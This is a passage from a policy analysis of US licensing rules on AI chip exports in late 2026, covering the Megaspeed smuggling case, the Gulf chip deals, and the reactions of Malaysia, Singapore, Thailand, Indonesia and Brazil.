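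If those accounts are right, the Megaspeed case supports a different argument for licensing. A company can keep buying chips while officials hesitate to list it, but if the chips need a license, they can't be exported until officials approve it. Officials reluctant to restrict the company could still approve the license, but someone would have to make that decision, and congressional committees could later ask for the record.

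### Seeing the sale in advance

License applications let BIS see each sale before the chips ship and compare buyers across sellers. If a smuggler splits an order for 2,000 H100s among five new companies and five resellers, each reseller sees one smaller order. Only an agency that receives all five applications can notice that the companies share an address or a director.

BIS could get much of this information by requiring notification instead of a license. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has drafted regulatory text for an AI chip notification requirement. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* argues that existing laws make it difficult to collect detailed data on smuggling. BIS has some experience with notification, which its 2023 rule required for some less powerful chips going to China.

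The choice between licensing and notification depends largely on what happens when BIS is too busy to review a sale. A notification system lets a suspicious sale go ahead unless officials stop it in time, while licensing holds up even a legitimate sale until they approve it. Licensing is therefore better if one diverted cluster does much more harm than many delayed ones. Notification seems better if diversion is rare and BIS mainly lacks data.

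### Who has to prove what

If exports to a country require a license, a seller that ships without one can face a civil penalty regardless of what it believed about its customer. In practice, the requirement means the buyer has to supply evidence that it is a real business with a real use for the chips.

How far this shifts the burden of proof depends on the review standard. Under the presumption of approval that BIS adopted for most third-country buyers in 2023, the agencies still need a reason to refuse a license, and they might not find one if a company has no history and its paperwork is in order.

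The paperwork may also be false. ABC News reports that Singapore's government confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. A company willing to mislead customs officers would probably mislead BIS too. Licensing would still let BIS check the site before the chips arrive. A false statement on an application is also a violation in itself, so BIS could bring a case without tracing the chips to China. Neither advantage helps much if nobody visits the site or if the people responsible are beyond the reach of US law.

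### Leverage over host governments

The committee's letter proposed threatening to require licenses if a government would not police its own territory. Malaysia's actions in July 2025 suggest that such threats can work quickly. Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance US-origin AI chips ten days after the first reports that Commerce was drafting controls on Malaysia and Thailand. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025) notes that the move followed those reports. The trade ministry said the permits would close regulatory gaps while it considered adding the chips to its list of strategic items.

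The new permits may have covered less than they seemed to, because Malaysia based them on a "catch-all" power in its Strategic Trade Act that applies when an item might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* therefore says it is unclear how closely the ministry will look at exports for other purposes, including sales to Chinese technology companies for AI applications. Exporters must also attach a reexport license from the chips' country of origin. A US license requirement could make that check more useful, because Malaysian officials can spot a missing license much more easily than a lying buyer.

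BIS named Malaysia in November 2026, despite the country's permits and its promise in a trade agreement to align with US export controls. A former BIS official had thought the permits might persuade Washington to leave Malaysia out of its coming rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025). BIS also named Singapore, whose police had helped Commerce agents inspect a Megaspeed site. Other governments could conclude that they gain nothing by cooperating.

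Supporters can reply that Washington has more to offer now because it can ease an existing requirement in stages, by approving particular operators, speeding up licenses and finally removing the country from the list, whereas a government can give in to a threat only once. This seems right, but the offer would be much more persuasive if BIS said what a country must do to be removed.

The US also loses some goodwill by naming countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), made this objection to the worldwide tiers of 2025. It predicted that frontline NATO allies such as Poland would feel bitterly slighted, and treated the long-run response of middle-tier countries as the greater concern. The November rule offends far fewer governments, but it singles out each one by name as a country whose companies are a risk. Singapore responded by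 calling itself a "trusted international business hub" and saying it was discussing the details with US authorities (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

### What honest buyers pay

In The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), a Thai technology industry source expects the new rule to raise procurement costs, delay data center projects and make operators spend more on checking their customers. Operators might also leave more chips idle because they can serve fewer customers.

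The country requirement causes only some of these burdens. Thai operators have to investigate their customers mainly because of the separate control on computing power for Chinese companies, which applies in every foreign country. If BIS dropped Thailand from the list, operators would no longer have to apply for licenses and wait for them, but most of the customer checks would remain.

Whether the rest is a fair price depends on how common diversion is. Suppose that reviewers stop 80 percent of the smugglers who apply and wrongly block 5 percent of the honest buyers (the numbers are invented). Among 1,000 applications:

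| Share of applicants who are smugglers | Smugglers stopped | Honest buyers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 16 | 49 |
| 20 percent | 160 | 40 |

BIS blocks about three honest buyers for every smuggler it stops in the first case, but only one for every four smugglers in the second. This difference is the best reason to require licenses by country instead of worldwide, but this reason holds only if smugglers are more common in the countries BIS has picked.

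Supporters also say that BIS can spare reliable buyers through exclusions and advance approvals. So far, this argument holds better for American companies than for others. A Thai operator could try to become a validated end user, but that status is slow to get and easy to lose. The operator will probably need an ordinary license for its first order.

### Moving to a sixth country

Smugglers can evade a list of five countries by routing chips through a sixth. The Secretary of Commerce's power to add countries will deter them only if the Secretary uses it quickly, but sixteen months passed between the first reports of a draft rule covering Malaysia and Thailand and the rule that finally covered them.

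Relocation is also a bigger threat with some kinds of diversion than with others. A reseller can register a company in Manila and change the delivery address within weeks, but a data center operator needs land, power and cooling, and will have trouble moving a large project before BIS notices. Country licensing should therefore do more to control where large clusters are built than to stop servers from passing through a warehouse.

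Chips bought before the rule are another weak point. A Malaysian company that bought H100s in 2025 now needs a license to sell them to another Malaysian company. It apparently does not need one to ship them to the Philippines, unless it knows the buyer or use is one that BIS restricts everywhere. A smuggler could therefore buy used servers in Malaysia and send them to China through Manila. The Secretary could close that route by designating the Philippines, but smugglers could then ship through another country that has not been designated.

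### Why these five countries

The list leaves out the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but the older license requirements that the rule restored already cover both.

Why BIS chose these five from the remaining countries is less clear. In April 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Nvidia about customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, singling out Malaysia and Singapore, according to Claims Journal (2025). Only four of the five countries BIS named are in Asia, so BIS left out at least seven of the 11, though exports to some of those may already have required licenses. Neither the committee's inquiry nor the 2025 draft covered Brazil.

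BIS may have good intelligence about Brazil that it can't publish. It may also have wanted to cover a country where data center construction was about to grow rapidly. Baker Botts' *Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy* says surging chip shipments and data center investment drove the earlier scrutiny of Malaysia and Thailand. But legitimate data center growth can also cause a surge in chip shipments.

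Both sides have tended to argue from trade figures. The committee cited Singapore's large share of Nvidia's revenue, and Thailand responded to its listing by citing a chip import share of 0.7 percent, according to a headline in The Nation Thailand. Neither figure measures diversion, because the number of chips a country imports does not determine what share of them is smuggled out. It would be more useful to compare the share of each country's chips that ends up with prohibited users, both for the five listed countries and for similar ones that BIS left out.

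### The exclusion for American companies

The exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States is the hardest part of the policy to defend as fair. The Nation Thailand reports that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are likely to benefit, and that analysts expect some corporate customers to switch to them for more certain access to the latest chips. A Thai competitor with a clean record could lose those customers only because its chip deliveries are less predictable.

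The security argument for the exclusion is that Washington can investigate and punish an American parent company. That is a good reason to treat Microsoft differently from a company registered last month, but a much weaker one for treating it differently from a large Japanese cloud company, whose government is a close partner with its own export controls. The Japanese company could have applied for a single approval to build data centers in most of the world under the AI Diffusion Rule, but the November rule requires it to get a license for even its first chip in Malaysia.

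BIS could fix much of this by offering the same exclusion, with the same reporting requirements, to companies based in close partner countries. It would have to trust those governments to help it investigate, but it was prepared to do that in 2025. Limiting the exclusion to American companies makes it look partly like industrial policy, although it may also have made the rule easier to get approved by an administration that wants American cloud companies to expand abroad.

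Requiring licenses may also serve a strategic purpose. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, President Trump channels Chinese companies' remote access through large American cloud providers. If Washington expects Chinese companies to rent some American computing power regardless of its policy, it might prefer that they rent from providers it can order to cut them off. This would not reassure supporters of a complete ban. But Rhodium argues that even this more permissive policy requires stopping smuggling and unregulated remote access, so some form of licensing could appeal to people who disagree about how much computing power China should get.

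### The facts that would settle it

The case for licensing by country depends on several factual questions:

- How many diverted chips passed through companies that BIS had no reason to suspect at the time? If most went through companies it already knew about, faster listings might do nearly as well.
- Is diversion really more common in the five countries than in similar countries, as a share of the chips delivered there?
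- Can reviewers tell a front company from an honest new one, and how long do they take?
- How much of the illicit trade moves elsewhere when one country comes under licensing, and how quickly can the Secretary follow it?
- Do governments respond by prosecuting smugglers and inspecting data centers, or mainly by issuing new rules?

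## The case for selling to partner countries on negotiated terms

The opposing view is that the United States should sell AI chips widely to partner countries, write security terms into agreements with their governments and largest buyers, and punish only companies it catches diverting chips. The Trump administration came close to this position in May 2025, when it shelved the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent, BIS said the rule had "stifled American innovation" and given trading partners "second-tier" status. BIS published warning signs to help sellers spot diversion, and in the same week President Trump visited the Gulf and announced AI deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

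### Why supporters want wide sales

Supporters of negotiated sales most often argue that countries unable to buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. In January 2025, Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association (the American chipmakers' trade group) and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (a think tank) warned that the Diffusion Rule would push buyers toward competitors. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt said that American leadership in AI depends on being able to export AI to allies.

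The Gulf offers some evidence for this. *Trump’s AI thaw*, an analysis by the European think tank ECFR, reports that the 2023 license requirement halted or delayed major projects there and frustrated officials who preferred American technology. Chinese companies then offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. Huawei also tried to sell the UAE its own AI chips, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* and others. But these offers do not show that any sales followed, and the UAE kept pressing Washington for Nvidia's chips.

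Some supporters focus more on the total computing power of the United States and its partners than on who supplies the Gulf. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the rivalry with China a "compute marathon" and argues that the United States must build more capacity abroad to stay ahead. Before the war with Iran began in February 2026, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than the United States, according to a model cited in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). This argument works if electricity and construction limit American AI companies. If a chip shortage limits them instead, sending chips to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for Texas and doesn't increase the total.

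The claim that foreign sales pay for American research is also weaker when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, because losing one buyer then costs it little revenue. The claim is stronger over the long run, because a region that builds its data centers around Huawei's chips and software may not switch back.

Supporters also doubt that anyone could smuggle a large cluster out of a known data center. As White House AI adviser in 2025, David Sacks argued that AI servers are two-ton racks that an inspector can count. According to Just Security, 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, fill a 100-megawatt data center. If a buyer resold half of them, a visitor would see the empty space, and the electricity use would fall. This argument is strong for a large company with a known site and a lot to lose, but weak for a small reseller with a few eight-chip servers in a warehouse.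 An inspector who counts racks also can't tell who is using them over the internet.

Finally, blanket licensing can hurt partner countries before BIS has refused a single license. A week after the November 2026 rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. The rule required licenses but did not ban sales, so Nvidia may have been acting partly out of caution after the Megaspeed scandal.

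### A program to promote exports

The administration has acted on this view through the American AI Exports Program, which it now calls the American SI Exports Program. Commerce invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and data storage with models, security and applications. The program excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to a memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said the program received 78 applications, three times as many as expected, and called the competition "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

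Commerce chose 33 of these groups on November 16, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that US commercial diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The chosen groups also get faster export control reviews, priority in talks between governments and priority referrals for federal financing. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that they do not get an export contract. On the same day, BIS released its new license requirement for five countries. A group selling chips to a Malaysian company therefore needed a license that it had not needed the week before, and the program sped up the review for that license but did not waive it.

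Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the AI Exports Program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Microsoft, which leads one of the groups, needs little government help to find foreign customers. The criticism applies even more to the program's second phase, which opened on November 30 and lets companies apply for support for a single deal they have already identified.

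### What the Gulf agreements contained

The May 2025 agreement with the UAE included plans for a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. A news summary from Particle.news, *U.S. Partners with Gulf States on AI Infrastructure, Reversing Export Restrictions*, mentions a provision for matching investment in American infrastructure. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the US economy, according to ServerNews. Early reports said that the UAE could import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year and that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, would receive 18,000 for one project (Particle.news, *Trump Finalizes AI Export Deals with Gulf States*).

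The agreements did not remove the license requirement, and the U.S. Department of Commerce issued few licenses over the next six months. In November 2025, the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that Humain and the Emirati company G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 Blackwell chips. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years. But even at the TPP of the older B200, 35,000 chips come to about 1.26 billion TPP, or 1.6 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let all ordinary license applicants in the UAE buy in three years.

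Commerce attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to both approvals but did not publish them. It reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, according to Just Security.

BIS went much further for the UAE in July 2026. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), it moved the country out of D:4, which had triggered the chip license requirement, and into A:5, the group of closer partners. Some press coverage described the chips as license-free for the whole country, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. In fact, BIS kept the requirement and exempted a list of buyers:

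| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment under the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license, but state-owned companies and contractors are not covered |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | License required, with favorable review |
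| Everyone else | License required, unless BIS adds the company to the list |

The largest American cloud companies therefore no longer need a license to equip their own data centers in the UAE, although smaller American companies still do. Companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce is supposed to decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Saudi Arabia got no such change, so Humain still needs licenses.

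### What had arrived by late 2026

Deliveries have been far smaller than announced. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. G42 had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size before the July rule, according to Just Security, which blames slow licensing and disputes within the administration.

In December 2026, G42's data center company finished two buildings meant to supply the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 megawatts of computing capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that they were entering commissioning. The 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts. At 35,000 Blackwell chips per 100 megawatts, the two buildings would need about 70,000 chips, twice as many as Commerce had licensed G42 to buy in 2025. Their completion does not show how many chips are inside.

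Other projects have also moved ahead. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported in August on the expansion of Aleria, another Emirati company, which also includes a data center in the United States. Aleria was not on the July list, so its suppliers would have needed a license for any chips sent to the UAE. In October, Humain and Nvidia planned another 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

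The war has slowed construction and weakened the economic case for building in the Gulf. Iranian missiles and drones hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and as of August, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Just Security assumes a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. Under these fairly conservative assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

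### Secret terms and mixed motives

Critics of the Gulf deals object first to their secrecy. Because the security conditions are not public, nobody outside the two governments and the companies can tell whether inspectors may visit without notice or what happens if chips go missing. Even the Middle East Institute, which supports the exports, wants the US government to publish the requirements. Confidentiality is easier to justify for the negotiations than for the general conditions a buyer must meet.

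Critics also worry that the UAE can win security concessions with money or favors. BIS gave several reasons for the July rule: the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war with Iran, its investment of over $1 trillion in the American economy, its own export control system and its cooperation with a US export control officer posted there. Only the last two have much to do with whether chips will reach China. Supporters can fairly reply that the President may use chips to reward an ally, because Congress allowed export controls to serve foreign policy as well as national security. But an ally's help against Iran is little evidence of who will rent its data centers.

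The Trump family's business ties make these suspicions harder to dismiss. Just Security notes that the November 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. MGX, which was promised favorable review, used the same venture's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. The order of events does not prove that the investments led to the approvals. But if Commerce had published its conditions, outsiders could judge whether those conditions were strict enough to justify the approvals on security grounds.

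### Renting to China, and keeping leverage

The most serious security objection is that G42 could keep all its chips in Abu Dhabi and still rent them to Chinese companies. Before July 2026, Washington limited such rentals through conditions in individual licenses. Just Security warned in August that those limits had ended along with the license requirement.

BIS seems to have restored much of this protection in November. It had stated in the July rule that being on the UAE list does not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the regulations, and it later put the new data center control in that part. That control should therefore cover G42's data centers too, although license conditions could have been stricter. BIS did this through a general regulation, which is awkward for supporters of negotiated terms.

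A related objection is that the United States gave up its bargaining power for too little in return. According to ServerNews, G42 agreed to end its cooperation with China in return for American AI technology while preparing an earlier deal with Microsoft. This is probably the best example of a negotiated security term that mattered, and Washington got it because it could withhold technology G42 wanted. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the July rule, and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia.

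BIS kept some leverage by making the exemption for G42 and Core42 temporary. If the two firms have not become American companies by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would give US authorities more power over its owners, but the chips and most of the people running them could remain in Abu Dhabi.

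### How much licensing this view accepts

Few supporters of wide sales want to abolish export licenses. An opinion essay in the Washington Examiner supports the Gulf deals and also calls for "simpler, stricter, and more enforceable export controls". Commerce presented the 2025 licenses for G42 and Humain as a success for American AI, and it promises faster license reviews through its exports program. Under the July rule, a newly registered company in Dubai still needs a license for its first H100.

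The main disagreement is over buyers unknown to BIS in partner countries where it has not required licenses before. Supporters of country licensing want these buyers to wait for BIS approval. Supporters of wide sales would let the seller ship unless it sees a warning sign, and would have BIS punish the buyer if the chips are diverted. The two sides are much closer on very large purchases, because both expect the government to examine the buyer and set conditions.

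They also disagree about how a foreign company should earn an exemption. G42 got one through years of bargaining by a rich government that was also a wartime partner. A Malaysian data center company has no such government behind it, and it cannot offer to meet G42's security terms because it does not know what they were.

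## How the intermediary countries see the controls

The governments of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand responded mildly to the November 2026 rule. They asked Washington to explain the details and keep supplying legitimate companies, and they promised to act against smugglers. Local operators, investors and researchers were more openly worried, because local businesses bear most of the cost.

### Malaysia

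Data centers made up 0.4 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in 2021 (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent, or RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*).

People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. The trade minister, Johari Ghani, puts the maximum power demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23.5 gigawatts, which seems to include many sites still under construction. Most of the capacity at stake has therefore probably not opened yet.

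Under Malaysian law, the government learns little about who uses these data centers. Companies don't need a license to import AI chips, and operators don't have to disclose their end users. The permit that Malaysia introduced in July 2025 covers US AI chips leaving the country, so it does not affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor.

Teoh reports that Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and keep Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. For a large operator, this cap is looser than the new US threshold. A partner with 2,000 H100s could rent 980 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's cap, but BIS now requires a license above 757.

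Malaysia's government became stricter toward Megaspeed in November. On November 10, Johari said that Speedmatrix, the company's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether anyone had reexported the chips. By November 19, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Alhadjri and Zain report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026) that a deputy minister told parliament the same day that the government would review AI chip shipments with help from customs.

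After BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, the ministry had Malaysia's investment agency tell data centers not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. This goes further than the listing, which does not by itself stop a landlord from renting them a building.

Johari told operators to comply with the November rule too, and said it would give investors "clear direction". But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia contacted the US embassy and trade officials for clarification on the license requirements and services to third parties. Johari also said that Malaysia could not "simply accuse" and had not yet received evidence that any data center tenant had reexported chips in violation of US rules.

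### Singapore

Singapore accounts for a large share of Nvidia's revenue but uses only 1 percent of its chips, according to 2025 figures cited in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country and that it could manage the loss of some transshipment. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centers use.

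Singapore's government also wants to protect the country's reputation and attract AI companies. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said she was encouraged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind continued to set up activities there.

Singapore acted against suspected smuggling well before the November rule. Its police and customs began investigating several companies in February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud that month over server purchases. In June, Singapore let BIS inspect Megaspeed's site. It later gave Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, a stern warning and barred her from returning for knowingly giving police inaccurate information.

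These cases show that Singapore is willing to act, but also that its law has limits. The investigators were looking for false declarations and fraud. A company that truthfully told its supplier and customs that a server was going to China could violate US export controls without necessarily committing either offense.

Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server maker Supermicro (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). The American agencies may have had reason to hold back, since sharing evidence can compromise an investigation. But if the complaint is accurate, it weakens any American criticism that Singapore moved too slowly. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging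 US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the two governments have since agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases.

### Thailand

Thailand's Board of Investment approved 42 data center projects worth more than 750 billion baht between 2024 and 2026. Researchers at the Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, sorted the projects by their exposure to the November rule, according to the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (December 2026).

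The researchers rated 17 projects, worth 322 billion baht, as medium risk. These projects belong to Thai companies and their partners, who will have to get licenses and check their customers. Projects with a Chinese parent company were rated high risk, because BIS will mostly refuse them advanced chips. The researchers found at least two of these, worth 95 billion baht, but the Board of Investment's more detailed data show ten. A chip seller with less information than the board could easily miss the other eight.

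Thai officials have mostly played down the rule. Commerce Minister Suphajee Suthumpun said the effect might be small because chips from the United States make up 0.7 percent of Thailand's chip imports. She also gave a preliminary figure of 6 to 7 percent based on the customs codes in the US notice, according to Bangkokbiznews (November 2026). Neither figure is a good measure of Thailand's exposure, because both count imports from the United States and the rule also covers American-designed chips that arrive in servers from Taiwan. Suphajee said import figures could not settle how large the effect would be, because the rule also affects chip rental and services.

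Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the central bank also expected a limited effect, provided that Thai businesses can meet the US requirements and "clarify their investments". That may be hard for a company with a complicated ownership structure or many reseller customers.

So far, Thailand has mainly promised closer checks. Ang reports that Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, said the country did not want to be a hub for sending chips to China and would scrutinize data centers more closely. Santitarn Sathirathai, an assistant minister at the finance ministry, compared the US requirements to banks' identity checks on customers. He told the Thai news site Posttoday (2026) that Thailand needs to know who owns each data center, whom it serves and how it uses the technology, and should be finding this out anyway.

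### Indonesia and Brazil

Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect their operations and investment. BIS had put Indonesia on the list even though the country, like Singapore, had already helped American investigators. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested.

None of the seven companies that BIS listed in November is in Brazil, and BIS gave only the same general reason for naming the country, so Brazil has less to respond to. Brazilian operators still face the same license requirement as Malaysian ones. Brazil's government could not easily get the country removed by cracking down on a known smuggling network, as a Southeast Asian government might try to do.

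### Enforcing another country's law

Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. Sovereign states usually take this position. Singapore's parliament did not vote on the US rules, which BIS can change overnight, and its police need evidence of an offense under local law before they can charge anyone. Johari's demand for evidence rests on a similar principle.

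The United States replies that access to its technology is conditional. No country is entitled to Nvidia's chips, and a company that wants them can accept the conditions or buy something else. BIS can enforce most of those conditions without the host government's help, by refusing a license or cutting off future supplies.

This reply is persuasive for chips sold after November 19, 2026, because the buyer knows the terms. It is weaker for a Malaysian company that bought its chips earlier and now needs permission to rent them to certain customers. It also doesn't fully answer the governments' objection, because BIS has threatened to punish countries that "tolerate evasion". By threatening governments over what they do about other people's chips, BIS comes close to asking them to enforce US law.

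Malaysia is in a weaker position to object than Singapore, because it promised in its October 2025 trade agreement to align with US export controls. That may be one reason Johari told operators to comply before he had answers to his questions.

### Local operators and their lenders

Part of the damage to Malaysian data center companies came before the rule. YTL Power, whose data center business is an Nvidia partner, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week of November 10 as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. The *New York Times* had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a YTL data center (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

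Bankers told Teoh that same week that about half of financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. One said that "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation. An investigation can therefore hurt an operator long before BIS proves a violation.

The rule brought further losses, with shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company with a data center business, falling by as much as 19.35 percent on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not left, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

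A former manager of a Malaysian data center project gave a much gloomier estimate, that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, with half of that capacity meant for Chinese clients. If so, some of the lost capacity was speculative. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asian capacity at about 32 to 63 percent, a range so wide that any forecast of the damage is very uncertain.

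Companies with a more varied business should suffer less than operators that mainly rent out AI chips. Malaysian data centers also host social media and online shopping services, and the November rule exempts the recommender systems those services use.

The exclusion for American companies adds to the pressure on local ones. TDRI's researchers warn that it makes competition uneven and could concentrate Thailand's computing market in a few large American companies. They add that Thailand would still supply those companies with electricity and water but gain few direct jobs from their data centers.

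This probably helps explain why governments have been calmer than local operators. A government can count an American data center as foreign investment, even if it takes customers from a domestic company. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. Malaysia's investment figures may look fine if American companies build the data centers that Malaysian companies cannot.

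### What a government could offer

BIS has published no criteria for removal from the list, but a host government could plausibly offer inspections, customs records or stricter checks on data center customers.

Inspections are the easiest to arrange. Wong has offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore, and the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed is a precedent. Inspectors can see whether the servers are where the buyer said they would be, which BIS often cannot learn from the seller's paperwork.

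Sharing customs records would help trace servers that have moved. BIS can ask Nvidia and its manufacturers what they shipped, and Malaysian customs can check what entered and left the country. Comparing these records could reveal servers that arrived in Malaysia and left without a permit. But Washington would also have to share evidence, and Singapore's experience suggests that it might not.

Customer checks would address remote access, which a site visit can easily miss. Malaysia could require data centers to report who rents large amounts of computing power and who owns those customers. This would be Malaysia's most expensive concession, because Chinese companies might take their business elsewhere. TDRI's researchers warn more generally that China could retaliate over the US controls by restricting rare earths and other raw materials.

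Singapore seems to have gone furthest in its talks with Washington. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on November 17, and that they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to advanced US technology. Public accounts do not describe the talks as a negotiation over removing Singapore from the list. BIS could instead exempt named Singaporean buyers, as it did for some companies in the UAE, or process their licenses faster. Either step would solve much of Singapore's practical problem, but the country would remain on a list it finds embarrassing.

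Malaysia's reported contacts are about clarifying the rule. Thailand may be able to raise the rule in its wider trade talks. Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul and President Trump announced on November 17 that they had settled the main points of a trade agreement, but they have published only broad principles, and the final text still has to go to Thailand's parliament. The agreement could include a promise on export controls like the one Malaysia made, although that promise did not keep Malaysia off the list.

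## Whether Congress should bind the executive

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are dealing with an executive that can change most of its chip rules overnight, so any concession they win may not last. Many members of Congress have a similar worry about the controls on China and want to write some of those controls into law so that a President cannot relax them alone. The final text of the annual defense bill, which congressional leaders released on December 8, 2026, reportedly includes several of their proposals.

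### Reversals and deals

The executive has changed direction often. Elections are meant to allow some reversals, such as the Trump administration's rejection of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. But the Trump administration has also reversed its own decisions on licenses for Nvidia's H20 and on the Affiliates Rule. Supporters of a statute have a stronger argument against reversals like these, because companies had little chance to anticipate them.

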